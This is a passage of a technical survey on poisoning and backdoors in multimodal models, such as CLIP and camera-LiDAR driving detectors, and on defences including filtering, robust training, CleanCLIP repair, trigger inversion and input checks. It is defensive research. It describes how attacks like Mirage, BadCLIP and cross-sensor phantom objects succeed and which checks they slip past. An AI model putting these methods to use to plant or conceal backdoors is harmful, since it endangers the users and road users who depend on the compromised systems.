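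The last row of the table describes *Mirage*, which adds a cluster of points to cars in the LiDAR sweeps and keeps their correct labels. The trained detector then identifies pedestrians and cyclists as cars when they carry the cluster. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the attack worked 73% of the time on one LiDAR detector in simulation. Comparing detected objects across the streams doesn't reveal the poisoning, because the poisoned objects really are cars.

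### Checking position, time and motion

A finer check projects the LiDAR points into the image. For a point x metres to the right of the camera and z metres ahead, the pixel column is

u = c + f × x / z

where c is the centre column and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 700, a point 2 metres to the right and 20 metres ahead lands 70 pixels right of centre. Points from a car should land on the car in the image. If they land on empty road, one stream may be false or out of place.

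Small calibration errors limit this check. If the camera has turned by half a degree, points near the centre of the image move by about 6 pixels (700 × tan 0.5°), a quarter of the width of a car 50 metres away. The operator should therefore check for miscalibration first, for instance with a detector like the one in *Cal or No Cal?* (2025). That detector's training data omits errors between those labelled normal and those labelled faults, because cases near the boundary look almost the same. The projection also can't expose a flat printed trigger on a car, since the points still land where they should.

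Timing needs its own check because fusion systems usually pair camera frames and LiDAR sweeps by timestamp, without comparing their content. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues exploited this in live systems by delaying authentic data (*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, 2025). A delay of one LiDAR frame cut precision in detecting cars by up to 88.5%, and a delay of three camera frames cut accuracy in tracking them by 73%. False timestamps could similarly mismatch training data if its builder pairs recordings by timestamp.

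An operator can detect a time shift between two streams by estimating motion from each one separately and finding the shift at which the estimates match best. If a vehicle turns at 20 degrees per second, a sweep that is a tenth of a second late is off by 2 degrees, or about 1.7 metres at a distance of 50 metres. A consistent shift over a whole drive suggests a clock fault or tampering. The check works only on records with movement, because a parked vehicle in an empty street provides no motion to compare.

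Other motion checks test whether an object moves plausibly for its class. They would flag an object labelled as a pedestrian that travels at the speed of a car. PercepGuard does this for live systems, and PhyScout looks for conflicts between sensors. Shahriar and colleagues argue that both would miss their attack, because delayed data still shows plausible motion and a small delay causes no obvious conflict.

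### Predicting one stream from another

A model can also learn to predict one stream from the others, and the size of its prediction error then measures how suspicious a sample is. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) does this for machine sensors. Its model is trained only on data from healthy machines, so a reading that doesn't fit the other sensors produces a large error. A model that reconstructed each stream from itself might copy the fault and produce little error.

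To screen for poisoned data, the predictor needs to train on recordings that the attacker could not reach, the equivalent of data from a healthy machine. If it trains on the suspect data, it may learn the attacker's changes too. The predictor also has to predict something that the other sensor can reveal. LiDAR can help predict where a car's outline falls in the image, but not what is printed on its door.

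All these comparisons assume that the attacker altered only one stream. Khan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated a false object at the same place in both the camera image and the LiDAR sweep. It fooled a perception model in 85.5% of attempts on 400 KITTI scenes. The experiment emulated live spoofing, but the same edits to training files would pass a check for agreement between sensors.

### Tests of attacks and tests of detection

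Research on sensor security deals mostly with deployed systems. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, for example, survey live attacks on cars, ground robots and drones and the countermeasures against them. The recent studies that bear on training data fall into three groups:

| Study | What is wrong with the data | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | Poisoned LiDAR sweeps, false labels | Attack on training |
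| *Mirage* | Poisoned LiDAR sweeps, correct labels | Attack on training |
| Shahriar and colleagues | Delayed frames or sweeps | Attack on a live system |
| Khan | False object in both sensors | Emulated attack on a live system |
| *Cal or No Cal?* | Misaligned sensors | Detection of faults |
| Freund and colleagues | Annotation errors | Detection of mistakes |
| *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* | Machine faults | Detection of faults |

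The studies that test detection use accidental faults and mistakes rather than deliberate poison, and the studies that poison training data test only the attacks. Success at detecting faults is weak evidence that a check would detect poison, because an attacker can adapt to the check. Detection rates from live spoofing don't transfer directly to dataset screening either. A live check has to decide within a fraction of a second, whereas someone screening a dataset can use later frames, other drives through the same street and slower models. But a dataset also has labels that an attacker could have falsified, and a live system has none.

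### Which TraceGuard signals could work for sensors

Neighbour support, the support gap and neighbour disagreement need only an embedding for each stream, so they work without text. The agreement count, the cutoff and the search for a sharp drop do too. For example, an operator could find the LiDAR sweeps most similar to a given one and check whether their camera frames are also similar. Two streams allow two directions of comparison, and three streams, such as camera, LiDAR and radar, allow six.

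Labels can serve as another stream, with each label compared to those of similar objects. Suppose the LiDAR points of a car resemble those of three others whose boxes are 4.1, 4.3 and 4.5 metres long. A 1.1-metre box for that car would have very low support, even if every sensor reading were authentic. This comparison is suited to detecting BadFusion and the LiDAR attack by Chaturvedi and colleagues. It requires an encoder that groups similar objects together, but no trusted detectors.

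Driving data would require two changes. First, the operator should take neighbours only from other drives, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and a poisoned record's closest neighbours may be poisoned frames from the same few seconds. Second, the operator should compare embeddings of single objects, which should work better than embeddings of whole frames because a trigger occupies a tiny part of a street scene.

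Sensor data has no direct equivalent of phrase frequency or phrase removal. An operator could search for small image patches or point clusters that recur in many records, then mask each one and test whether the streams agree better without it. This is much harder than matching words because the same object looks different from different angles, and real streets contain many repeated patterns, such as number plates and road signs.

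Filtering could be much less effective without these two signals. When Li and colleagues left them out, five image-text attacks still succeeded between 50% and 100% of the time after filtering. Robot demonstrations are an exception because they come with written instructions, to which phrase signals could apply directly. Those signals would help little against State Backdoor, which leaves the instructions authentic.

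## Training, repair and live checks when a poisoned stream may remain

Even a small amount of poison left after filtering can keep an attack working. A builder can still train in a way that weakens the attack, repair the finished model, search it for hidden triggers or check inputs while the model is in use. Researchers have tested some of these measures on poisoned training data and others only on false inputs to a clean model.

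### Fusion that looks for the stream that disagrees

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* describes an early defence against tampering with one stream, which adds a small "odd-one-out" network to a three-stream fusion model. The network outputs four probabilities, one for each stream being the altered one and one for no stream being altered. During training, the trainer gives it clean inputs and inputs with an adversarial change to one stream. The trainer knows which stream was changed, so the correct output needs no human labelling.

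The model also learns four ways of combining features. One uses every stream, and each of the others leaves one out. The result is a weighted sum:

final features = sum over the four combinations of (probability from the odd-one-out network × features from that combination)

If the network estimates a 90% probability that the camera has been altered, the combination without the camera gets 90% of the weight, so the camera can influence only the remaining 10%.

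The table shows accuracy for action recognition and average precision for car detection. The last column shows results for a model trained without the attacked stream, which are roughly the best achievable.

| Task | Attacked stream | Joined features | With odd-one-out network | Model without that stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Video frames | 0% | 16.8% | 21.9% |
| Actions | Motion | 0% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
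| Actions | Sound | 0% | 22.1% | 25.6% |
| Cars | Camera | 14.3% | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Cars | LiDAR depth | 1.6% | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Cars | Stereo depth | 3.6% | 89.8% | 92.8% |

Without an attack, precision on cars fell from 93.5% to 90.6%, while accuracy on actions rose from 30.2% to 31.4%. Training takes fairly little compute because the encoders stay unchanged. For the car detector, it adjusted only about 3.3% of the parameters.

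Averaging the streams' separate predictions, a form of late fusion, also scored 0% on actions under attack. The attacker in this experiment could adjust the false input until one stream's scores outweighed the other two. Late fusion did give partial protection against backdoors in video and sound.

The odd-one-out network needs streams that contain much of the same information. It identified the altered stream 94% to 98% of the time on the driving data, but 73% to 89% of the time on the action videos, where it also recognised only 67% of clean inputs as clean. It needs at least three streams to single out the false one, and even three may not be independent. In the car test, the stereo depth comes from camera images, so someone who tampers with the cameras could alter two of the three streams.

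All these tests fed false inputs to models whose encoders had learned from clean data. Poisoned training data could defeat the method in two ways. If the odd-one-out network and the fusion layers learn from poisoned records, the false labels train them to let the triggered stream through. A small trigger may also cause no disagreement between the streams, because the rest of the camera frame still matches the LiDAR sweep. Anyone using this design against poisoning should train the encoders, fusion layers and odd-one-out network on recordings the attacker could not reach, then test the design with a planted backdoor.

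### Dropping streams at random

Builders sometimes remove a whole stream from randomly chosen training records so that the model learns to work without it. This helps if a sensor fails, but probably does little against poison.

Suppose a camera-LiDAR dataset has 200 records with a trigger in the camera frame and a false label, and training drops each stream 20% of the time, independently. In each pass through the data, about 40 of the poisoned records lose their camera frame, leaving an authentic LiDAR sweep with a false label that thousands of clean records contradict. The other 160 keep the trigger, and about 32 of those lose their LiDAR sweep. Those 32 may strengthen the backdoor, because the model has only the triggered frame to associate with the false label.

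None of the studies cited here tests random dropping on poisoned data. Its main benefit here is indirect, because a model trained with missing streams gives more reliable answers when an operator removes a stream to check an input.

### What a certificate guarantees

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) drops most of every stream and gives a provable guarantee about the result. In its emotion-recognition test, a clip has 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames. The model makes a prediction for each of 100 random samples of the clip, each with only 5 video frames and 1,000 audio frames, and the most common prediction is the final answer.

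If an attacker changes 8 frames in each stream, a sample has about a 68% chance of containing none of the altered video frames and a 90% chance of containing none of the altered audio frames. The share of completely unaltered samples is therefore q ≈ 0.61. Leaving out small rounding terms, the answer cannot change if

p_A − p_B ≥ 2 × (1 − q)

where p_A is a cautious low estimate of how often the model predicts the winning label, and p_B is a cautious high estimate for the runner-up. With q = 0.61, the winner has to lead by 78 percentage points. More than 40% of the test clips met this condition and had the correct answer. With 10 changed frames in each stream, none did. That collapse is partly statistical, because the required lead rises to 93 points, and 100 predictions cannot establish such a large lead even if they all agree.

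The guarantee applies to one trained model and one input. With 99.9% confidence, changing up to a given number of elements in each stream will not change the model's answer. This holds regardless of how the model was trained, so in principle it covers a backdoor with a very small trigger. Most triggers would exceed the limit, since eight audio frames are about a ten-thousandth of the sound. Targeted poisoning is not covered because it requires no change to the input. Wang and colleagues tested only changes made while the model was in use, not poisoned models.

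The method needs 100 predictions per input. It also needs a model trained on thinned-out data, because ordinary models do poorly on such small samples. The results also suggest keeping fewer elements from the stream that an attacker can alter more easily, provided accuracy doesn't suffer. Listing who can write to each stream would help with that choice.

### Re-matching or holding back doubtful pairs

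RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP are defences for CLIP that have been tested on poisoned training data. All three rely on false image-caption pairs matching poorly early in training. Many authentic pairs about dogs move the encoders in the same direction, while a dog photo with a caption about bananas has few similar pairs to reinforce it.

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman introduced RoCLIP in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023). In every third pass through the data, RoCLIP replaces each image's own caption with the closest match to the image from a changing pool of random captions. A deer photo falsely captioned as a truck will then usually be paired with a caption that isn't about a truck. In the other passes, RoCLIP keeps the original pairs but randomly crops and recolours the images and slightly changes the wording of the captions.

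With one million pairs from CC3M, this cut successful targeted poisoning from 15 of 16 images to 2, and the success rate of a patch backdoor from 78% to 0%. Much of the protection may come from the random changes rather than the caption pool. In a smaller test with 100,000 pairs, those changes alone reduced the success rate of targeted poisoning from 75% to 12.5% and that of the backdoor from 42.3% to 0.33%. They added about 6% to the training time and improved the image features. Builders should probably use them anyway, though similar changes did not stop Shadowcast.

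The same team's SafeCLIP, which *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) describes, holds doubtful pairs back instead:

1. Train each encoder separately for five passes, images with images and texts with texts. False pairs can't form a link because the model never compares an image with a caption.
2. Train on all the pairs once, at about a hundredth of the usual learning rate, so that the image and text embeddings begin to line up.
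3. Measure the similarity of each pair and fit two bell curves to the results. Pairs with more than a 90% probability of belonging to the higher curve form the "safe" set.
4. Apply the usual CLIP training to the safe set only, and keep training the encoders separately on everything else.
5. After each pass, measure the similarities again and enlarge the safe set by 1%.

On the million-pair dataset, the first safe set contained 11.4% of the data, and its poison rate was 0.000375%, compared with 0.05% in the full dataset. Lowering the probability limit from 90% to 50% would have let in about four times as much data and raised the poison rate about 17-fold. After training, targeted poisoning failed on all four datasets tested, and the most successful backdoor worked 5% of the time. Average accuracy over ten classification tasks was about the same as for ordinary CLIP. The method adds time for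 the warm-up and for updating the safe set, which takes about a tenth as long as a normal pass.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, argue that a single embedding for a whole image can hide a local mismatch. Their method, OTCCLIP, compares parts of the image with individual words. It treats matching as a transport problem, in which it costs more to move weight from an image patch to a word that doesn't fit:

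cost of a caption = smallest possible sum of (weight moved from patch to word × (1 − their similarity))

OTCCLIP replaces each image's caption with the one from a pool of 10,000 that has the smallest optimal transport distance to the image. For example, an image might have two patches, a dog and some sand, and a caption with the words "dog" and "beach". If the similarity is 0.9 between the dog patch and "dog" and 0.8 between the sand patch and "beach", moving half the weight along each match gives a distance of ½ × (1 − 0.9) + ½ × (1 − 0.8) = 0.15. A caption about bananas, with similarities of about 0.1 throughout, would have a distance of about 0.9.

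Zhang and colleagues compared all three defences on a million CC3M pairs with a poison rate of 0.5%, ten times the rate in the main SafeCLIP tests:

| Training method | Targeted poisoning | Patch backdoor | Faint picture over the whole image | Average zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 93.75% | 93.25% | 99.3% | 10.4% |
| RoCLIP | 56.25% | 11.7% | 23.7% | 9.3% |
| SafeCLIP | 6.25% | 0% | 5.5% | 11.7% |
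| OTCCLIP | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 13.1% |

More poison makes these defences less reliable. On COCO, targeted poisoning still succeeded 25% of the time with SafeCLIP and 6.25% with OTCCLIP. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, SafeCLIP also held back more than 70% of the clean data.

RoCLIP's results are hard to reconcile. The original paper reports 12.5% success for targeted poisoning at a poison rate of 1%, but the table shows 56.25% at 0.5%. The table's accuracy figures for RoCLIP match the original paper's exactly, so they may not come from the same runs as the table's attack figures. In the SafeCLIP study, RoCLIP lost almost 10 percentage points of accuracy on the full CC3M dataset, but it trained for half as many passes as the other methods because longer training makes it easier to poison.

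None of the three methods needs a clean dataset, which makes them practical for someone training from scratch, but they all require control of the whole training process. OTCCLIP also has to solve many transport problems, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge could limit its use on large datasets. The largest test used only 3 million pairs, and no test included Shadowcast or MP-Nav, whose poisoned pairs look plausible. However, SafeCLIP stopped a backdoor in which the triggered images had correct captions, so it doesn't always need a visible mismatch between image and caption to work.

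### Retraining each encoder on its own stream

A builder who starts from a downloaded model can't change how it was first trained. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, repair such models by fine-tuning them on clean image-text pairs with two goals:

total loss = λ1 × ordinary CLIP loss + λ2 × separate loss for each encoder

The separate loss pulls each image toward an altered copy of itself and away from other images, and does the same for texts. A backdoor links a trigger in the image to words in the text stream, and training on images alone weakens that link.

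The researchers planted four backdoors in models trained on CC3M, using 1,500 poisoned pairs for each, then fine-tuned the models on 100,000 clean pairs. The table shows attack success and the range of accuracy on ordinary images.

| Fine-tuning | Patch | Faint picture | Slight warping | Patch with correct captions | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 83.6% | 18–19% |
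| CLIP loss only | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 70.1% | 18% |
| Separate loss only | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.9% | 11–13% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.5% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 18–19% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean pairs barely affected most of the backdoors, so a company can't assume that fine-tuning a downloaded model on its own clean data will remove a backdoor. The separate loss removed the backdoors but also damaged the useful links between images and words, which the CLIP loss preserves.

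CleanCLIP also worked on a much stronger model, OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs. Bansal and colleagues planted a patch backdoor in the model, then fine-tuned it on 250,000 clean pairs. Attack success fell from 94.6% to 17%, and accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%. A 17% success rate is still a serious problem if an attacker can try more than once.

The amount and source of the clean data matter. With 10,000 pairs instead of 100,000, the patch backdoor in the CC3M model still worked 53% of the time. Clean pairs from other datasets reduced average attack success to between 7% and 10% but lowered accuracy by almost 4 points. The data also have to be clean. Three of the four backdoors still succeeded 88% to 99% of the time when the same two losses were used in training on poisoned data.

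For someone who needs only an image classifier, a better option is to fine-tune the image encoder on labelled photos. Doing this with 50,000 photos reduced the attack success rate of all four backdoors to at most 0.17%. However, the model loses CLIP's ability to compare images with any text the user supplies, and the text encoder is unchanged.

BadCLIP, a later attack, is designed to resist this kind of repair. It optimises its trigger so that fine-tuning changes the poisoned links as little as possible. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that its own repair reduced BadCLIP's success rate from 98.36% to 0.49%, beating four earlier defences by 17.78%. If that means percentage points, the best earlier defence left BadCLIP working about 18% of the time. Li and colleagues list two more recent repairs: CleanerCLIP, which also fine-tunes the model, and RVPT, which trains a prompt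 instead.

### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

An inspector can also look for the backdoor itself using trigger reconstruction, or trigger inversion, which searches for one small change that makes a model give the same answer for many different inputs. In a backdoored model, the change that produces the attacker's chosen answer should be unusually small.

For a question-answering model, the search adjusts a word t in the question and a change f to the image's features to minimise

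average loss(target answer, model(question + t, image features + f))

The inspector doesn't know which answer the attacker targeted, so the search has to run for every possible answer. The lowest loss from these searches is the model's suspicion score.

*TIJO* (Sur, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the clean and backdoored models that Walmer and colleagues released. The table gives the chance that a backdoored model scores as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

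| Trigger in the backdoored models | Search question only | Search image only | Search both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Image only, plain patch | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Image only, patch designed for the detector | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Both needed | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

Searching one stream for a trigger works only if the trigger is in that stream. Searching each stream separately would find most single-stream backdoors but still miss many that need triggers in both. If the search changes only the question, the planted behaviour never appears because the image trigger is absent, so there is no signal that the search is close to the question trigger.

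The joint search has to work on image features rather than pixels, because the models' object detector may not detect a half-finished patch, which would leave the search with nothing to improve. Sur and colleagues therefore added the same change to the features of all 36 detected objects. When they changed only the most prominent object, the score for two-trigger backdoors fell from 0.92 to 0.72.

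A reconstructed trigger that works does not prove that a model has a backdoor, because clean models can also be made to give a particular answer reliably by changing the input. The success rate of the reconstructed triggers separated clean from two-trigger models hardly better than chance (0.53). The lowest loss was much more informative, but it was also close to zero for some clean models. Inspectors need the model's weights, a few clean examples and, to set the threshold, other models known to be clean or backdoored. Sur and colleagues had hundreds of those models, which few buyers could match. The search also doesn't transfer easily to chat models, because their possible answers can't be listed.

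CLIP presents a similar problem because a backdoor can link a trigger to any text. InverTune narrows the search by finding a single change to the pixels that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible. In a backdoored model, the wrong answers tend to concentrate on the attacker's target. If "mushroom" rises from 0.1% of predictions to 30%, for example, it becomes the suspected target. InverTune then reconstructs a small trigger for that label, finds the groups of neurons that react to it and retrains only those neurons to respond to triggered images as they do to clean ones.

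This method needs the weights and about a tenth as much clean data as earlier methods, but not the poisoned dataset. The reported drop in clean accuracy is 3.07%. The study's summary reports an average reduction in attack success of 97.87%, but that is exactly the drop for BadCLIP alone (98.36 − 0.49). Across all six attacks, attack success on image classification fell by an average of 89.88%. Sun and colleagues assume the backdoor is in the image encoder, so the results don't show whether the method would find one planted through text. It could also miss a target that isn't on the inspector's list of candidate labels.

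### Checking inputs in use

A company that can't repair a model can still try to catch triggered inputs. Niu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BDetCLIP*, use the text stream to test the image. For each class, a language model writes several accurate descriptions and one irrelevant sentence, which goes after the class name. For "goldfish", the descriptions might mention its colour and fins, while the irrelevant text might be about a busy street. The score is

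sum over all classes of (image's similarity to the descriptions − its similarity to the class name with the irrelevant sentence)

BDetCLIP scores an image by how much its similarity to text drops when irrelevant texts replace the class descriptions, and it rejects images whose score falls below a threshold. An ordinary image might have an average similarity of 0.24 to the descriptions and 0.18 to the irrelevant texts, a difference of 0.06 per class. A trigger ties the image's embedding to the target and hides much of the image's real content, so the averages might be 0.21 and 0.20, a difference of 0.01.

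The operator needs access to the embeddings but not the weights, and can write the texts once and reuse them. Niu and colleagues report better detection than with image-only checks. Their explanation assumes that the trigger is a meaningless pattern, so if the trigger is an ordinary object, changing the wording may affect its match with the text as it would for any other image content.

*BackdoorIDS* (2026) checks images for triggers without needing text or retraining. It gradually masks more of an image and records the embedding at each step. At first, a trigger draws most of the encoder's attention. Once the mask weakens the trigger, attention shifts to the rest of the image and the embedding jumps. The method groups the embeddings by density and flags the image if they form more than one cluster. It works with several kinds of encoder, including CLIP and the one in LLaVA-1.5, but must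 run the encoder many times per image. A trigger spread evenly over the picture might fade too gradually to cause a jump, and some clean images could cause one when the mask covers their main subject.

Both methods check images but not the user's text. A check on the image encoder may also miss a specially made image that activates a backdoor planted through text, because that backdoor is in the language model. Li and colleagues list two newer methods: PurMM, which suppresses parts of the image that attract abnormal attention, and Subspace Detection, which compares an image with variations of the text that the model predicts for it.

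For systems with other kinds of input, an operator can run the model again with each stream removed or replaced. Suppose a camera-LiDAR-radar system reports an empty road:

| Streams used | Output |
|---|---|
| All three | No car |
| LiDAR and radar | Car |
| Camera and radar | No car |
| Camera and LiDAR | No car |

Only removing the camera changes the answer, so the camera is suspect, although a false reflection in both LiDAR and radar would give the same pattern. The operator also needs a model that works with a stream missing, and it may be less accurate. In the odd-one-out study, the action model's accuracy fell from 30.2% to between 22% and 26% with one stream left out, even though the researchers trained separate models to work without the missing stream.

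Replacing a stream, rather than removing it, leaves no input missing. An operator could ask a suspect question about ten unrelated photos. If the answer is "wallet" every time, something in the question is probably controlling the output. But "What colour is a banana?" will also get the same answer for most photos, so the operator has to know how often ordinary questions behave this way. The test misses a backdoor that needs triggers in both streams, because replacing either stream removes a trigger and the answer then varies as usual.

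Live checks leave the model's accuracy unchanged, but every false alarm blocks or delays a legitimate input. They also can't be expected to catch targeted poisoning, because it has no trigger to detect.

### Choosing measures by situation

In each situation, the best way to test a measure is to plant a harmless backdoor, apply the measure, and then try every combination of streams. Buyers of finished systems usually have to ask the supplier to run this test.

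| Situation | Measures to try | What they need | Cost | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Filtering, then random image changes with SafeCLIP or OTCCLIP; for three or more sensors, odd-one-out fusion trained on trusted recordings | Control of training; trusted recordings for sensors | Longer training; little or no accuracy lost in small CLIP tests, about 3 points in car detection | Plausible pairs such as Shadowcast's; sensor triggers that cause no disagreement |
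| Fine-tuning a downloaded model | Joint trigger search; CleanCLIP or InverTune; supervised fine-tuning if only a classifier is needed | Weights; tens of thousands of clean pairs or labelled images | Up to about 4 points of accuracy for CLIP | Attacks built to survive repair; backdoors in the text encoder; poison in the new data |
| Buying a finished system | BDetCLIP or BackdoorIDS for images; repeated runs with streams removed or replaced; the supplier's test results | Access to embeddings, or at least permission to run the system repeatedly | Extra computing and false alarms | Targeted poisoning; backdoors that need several triggers |
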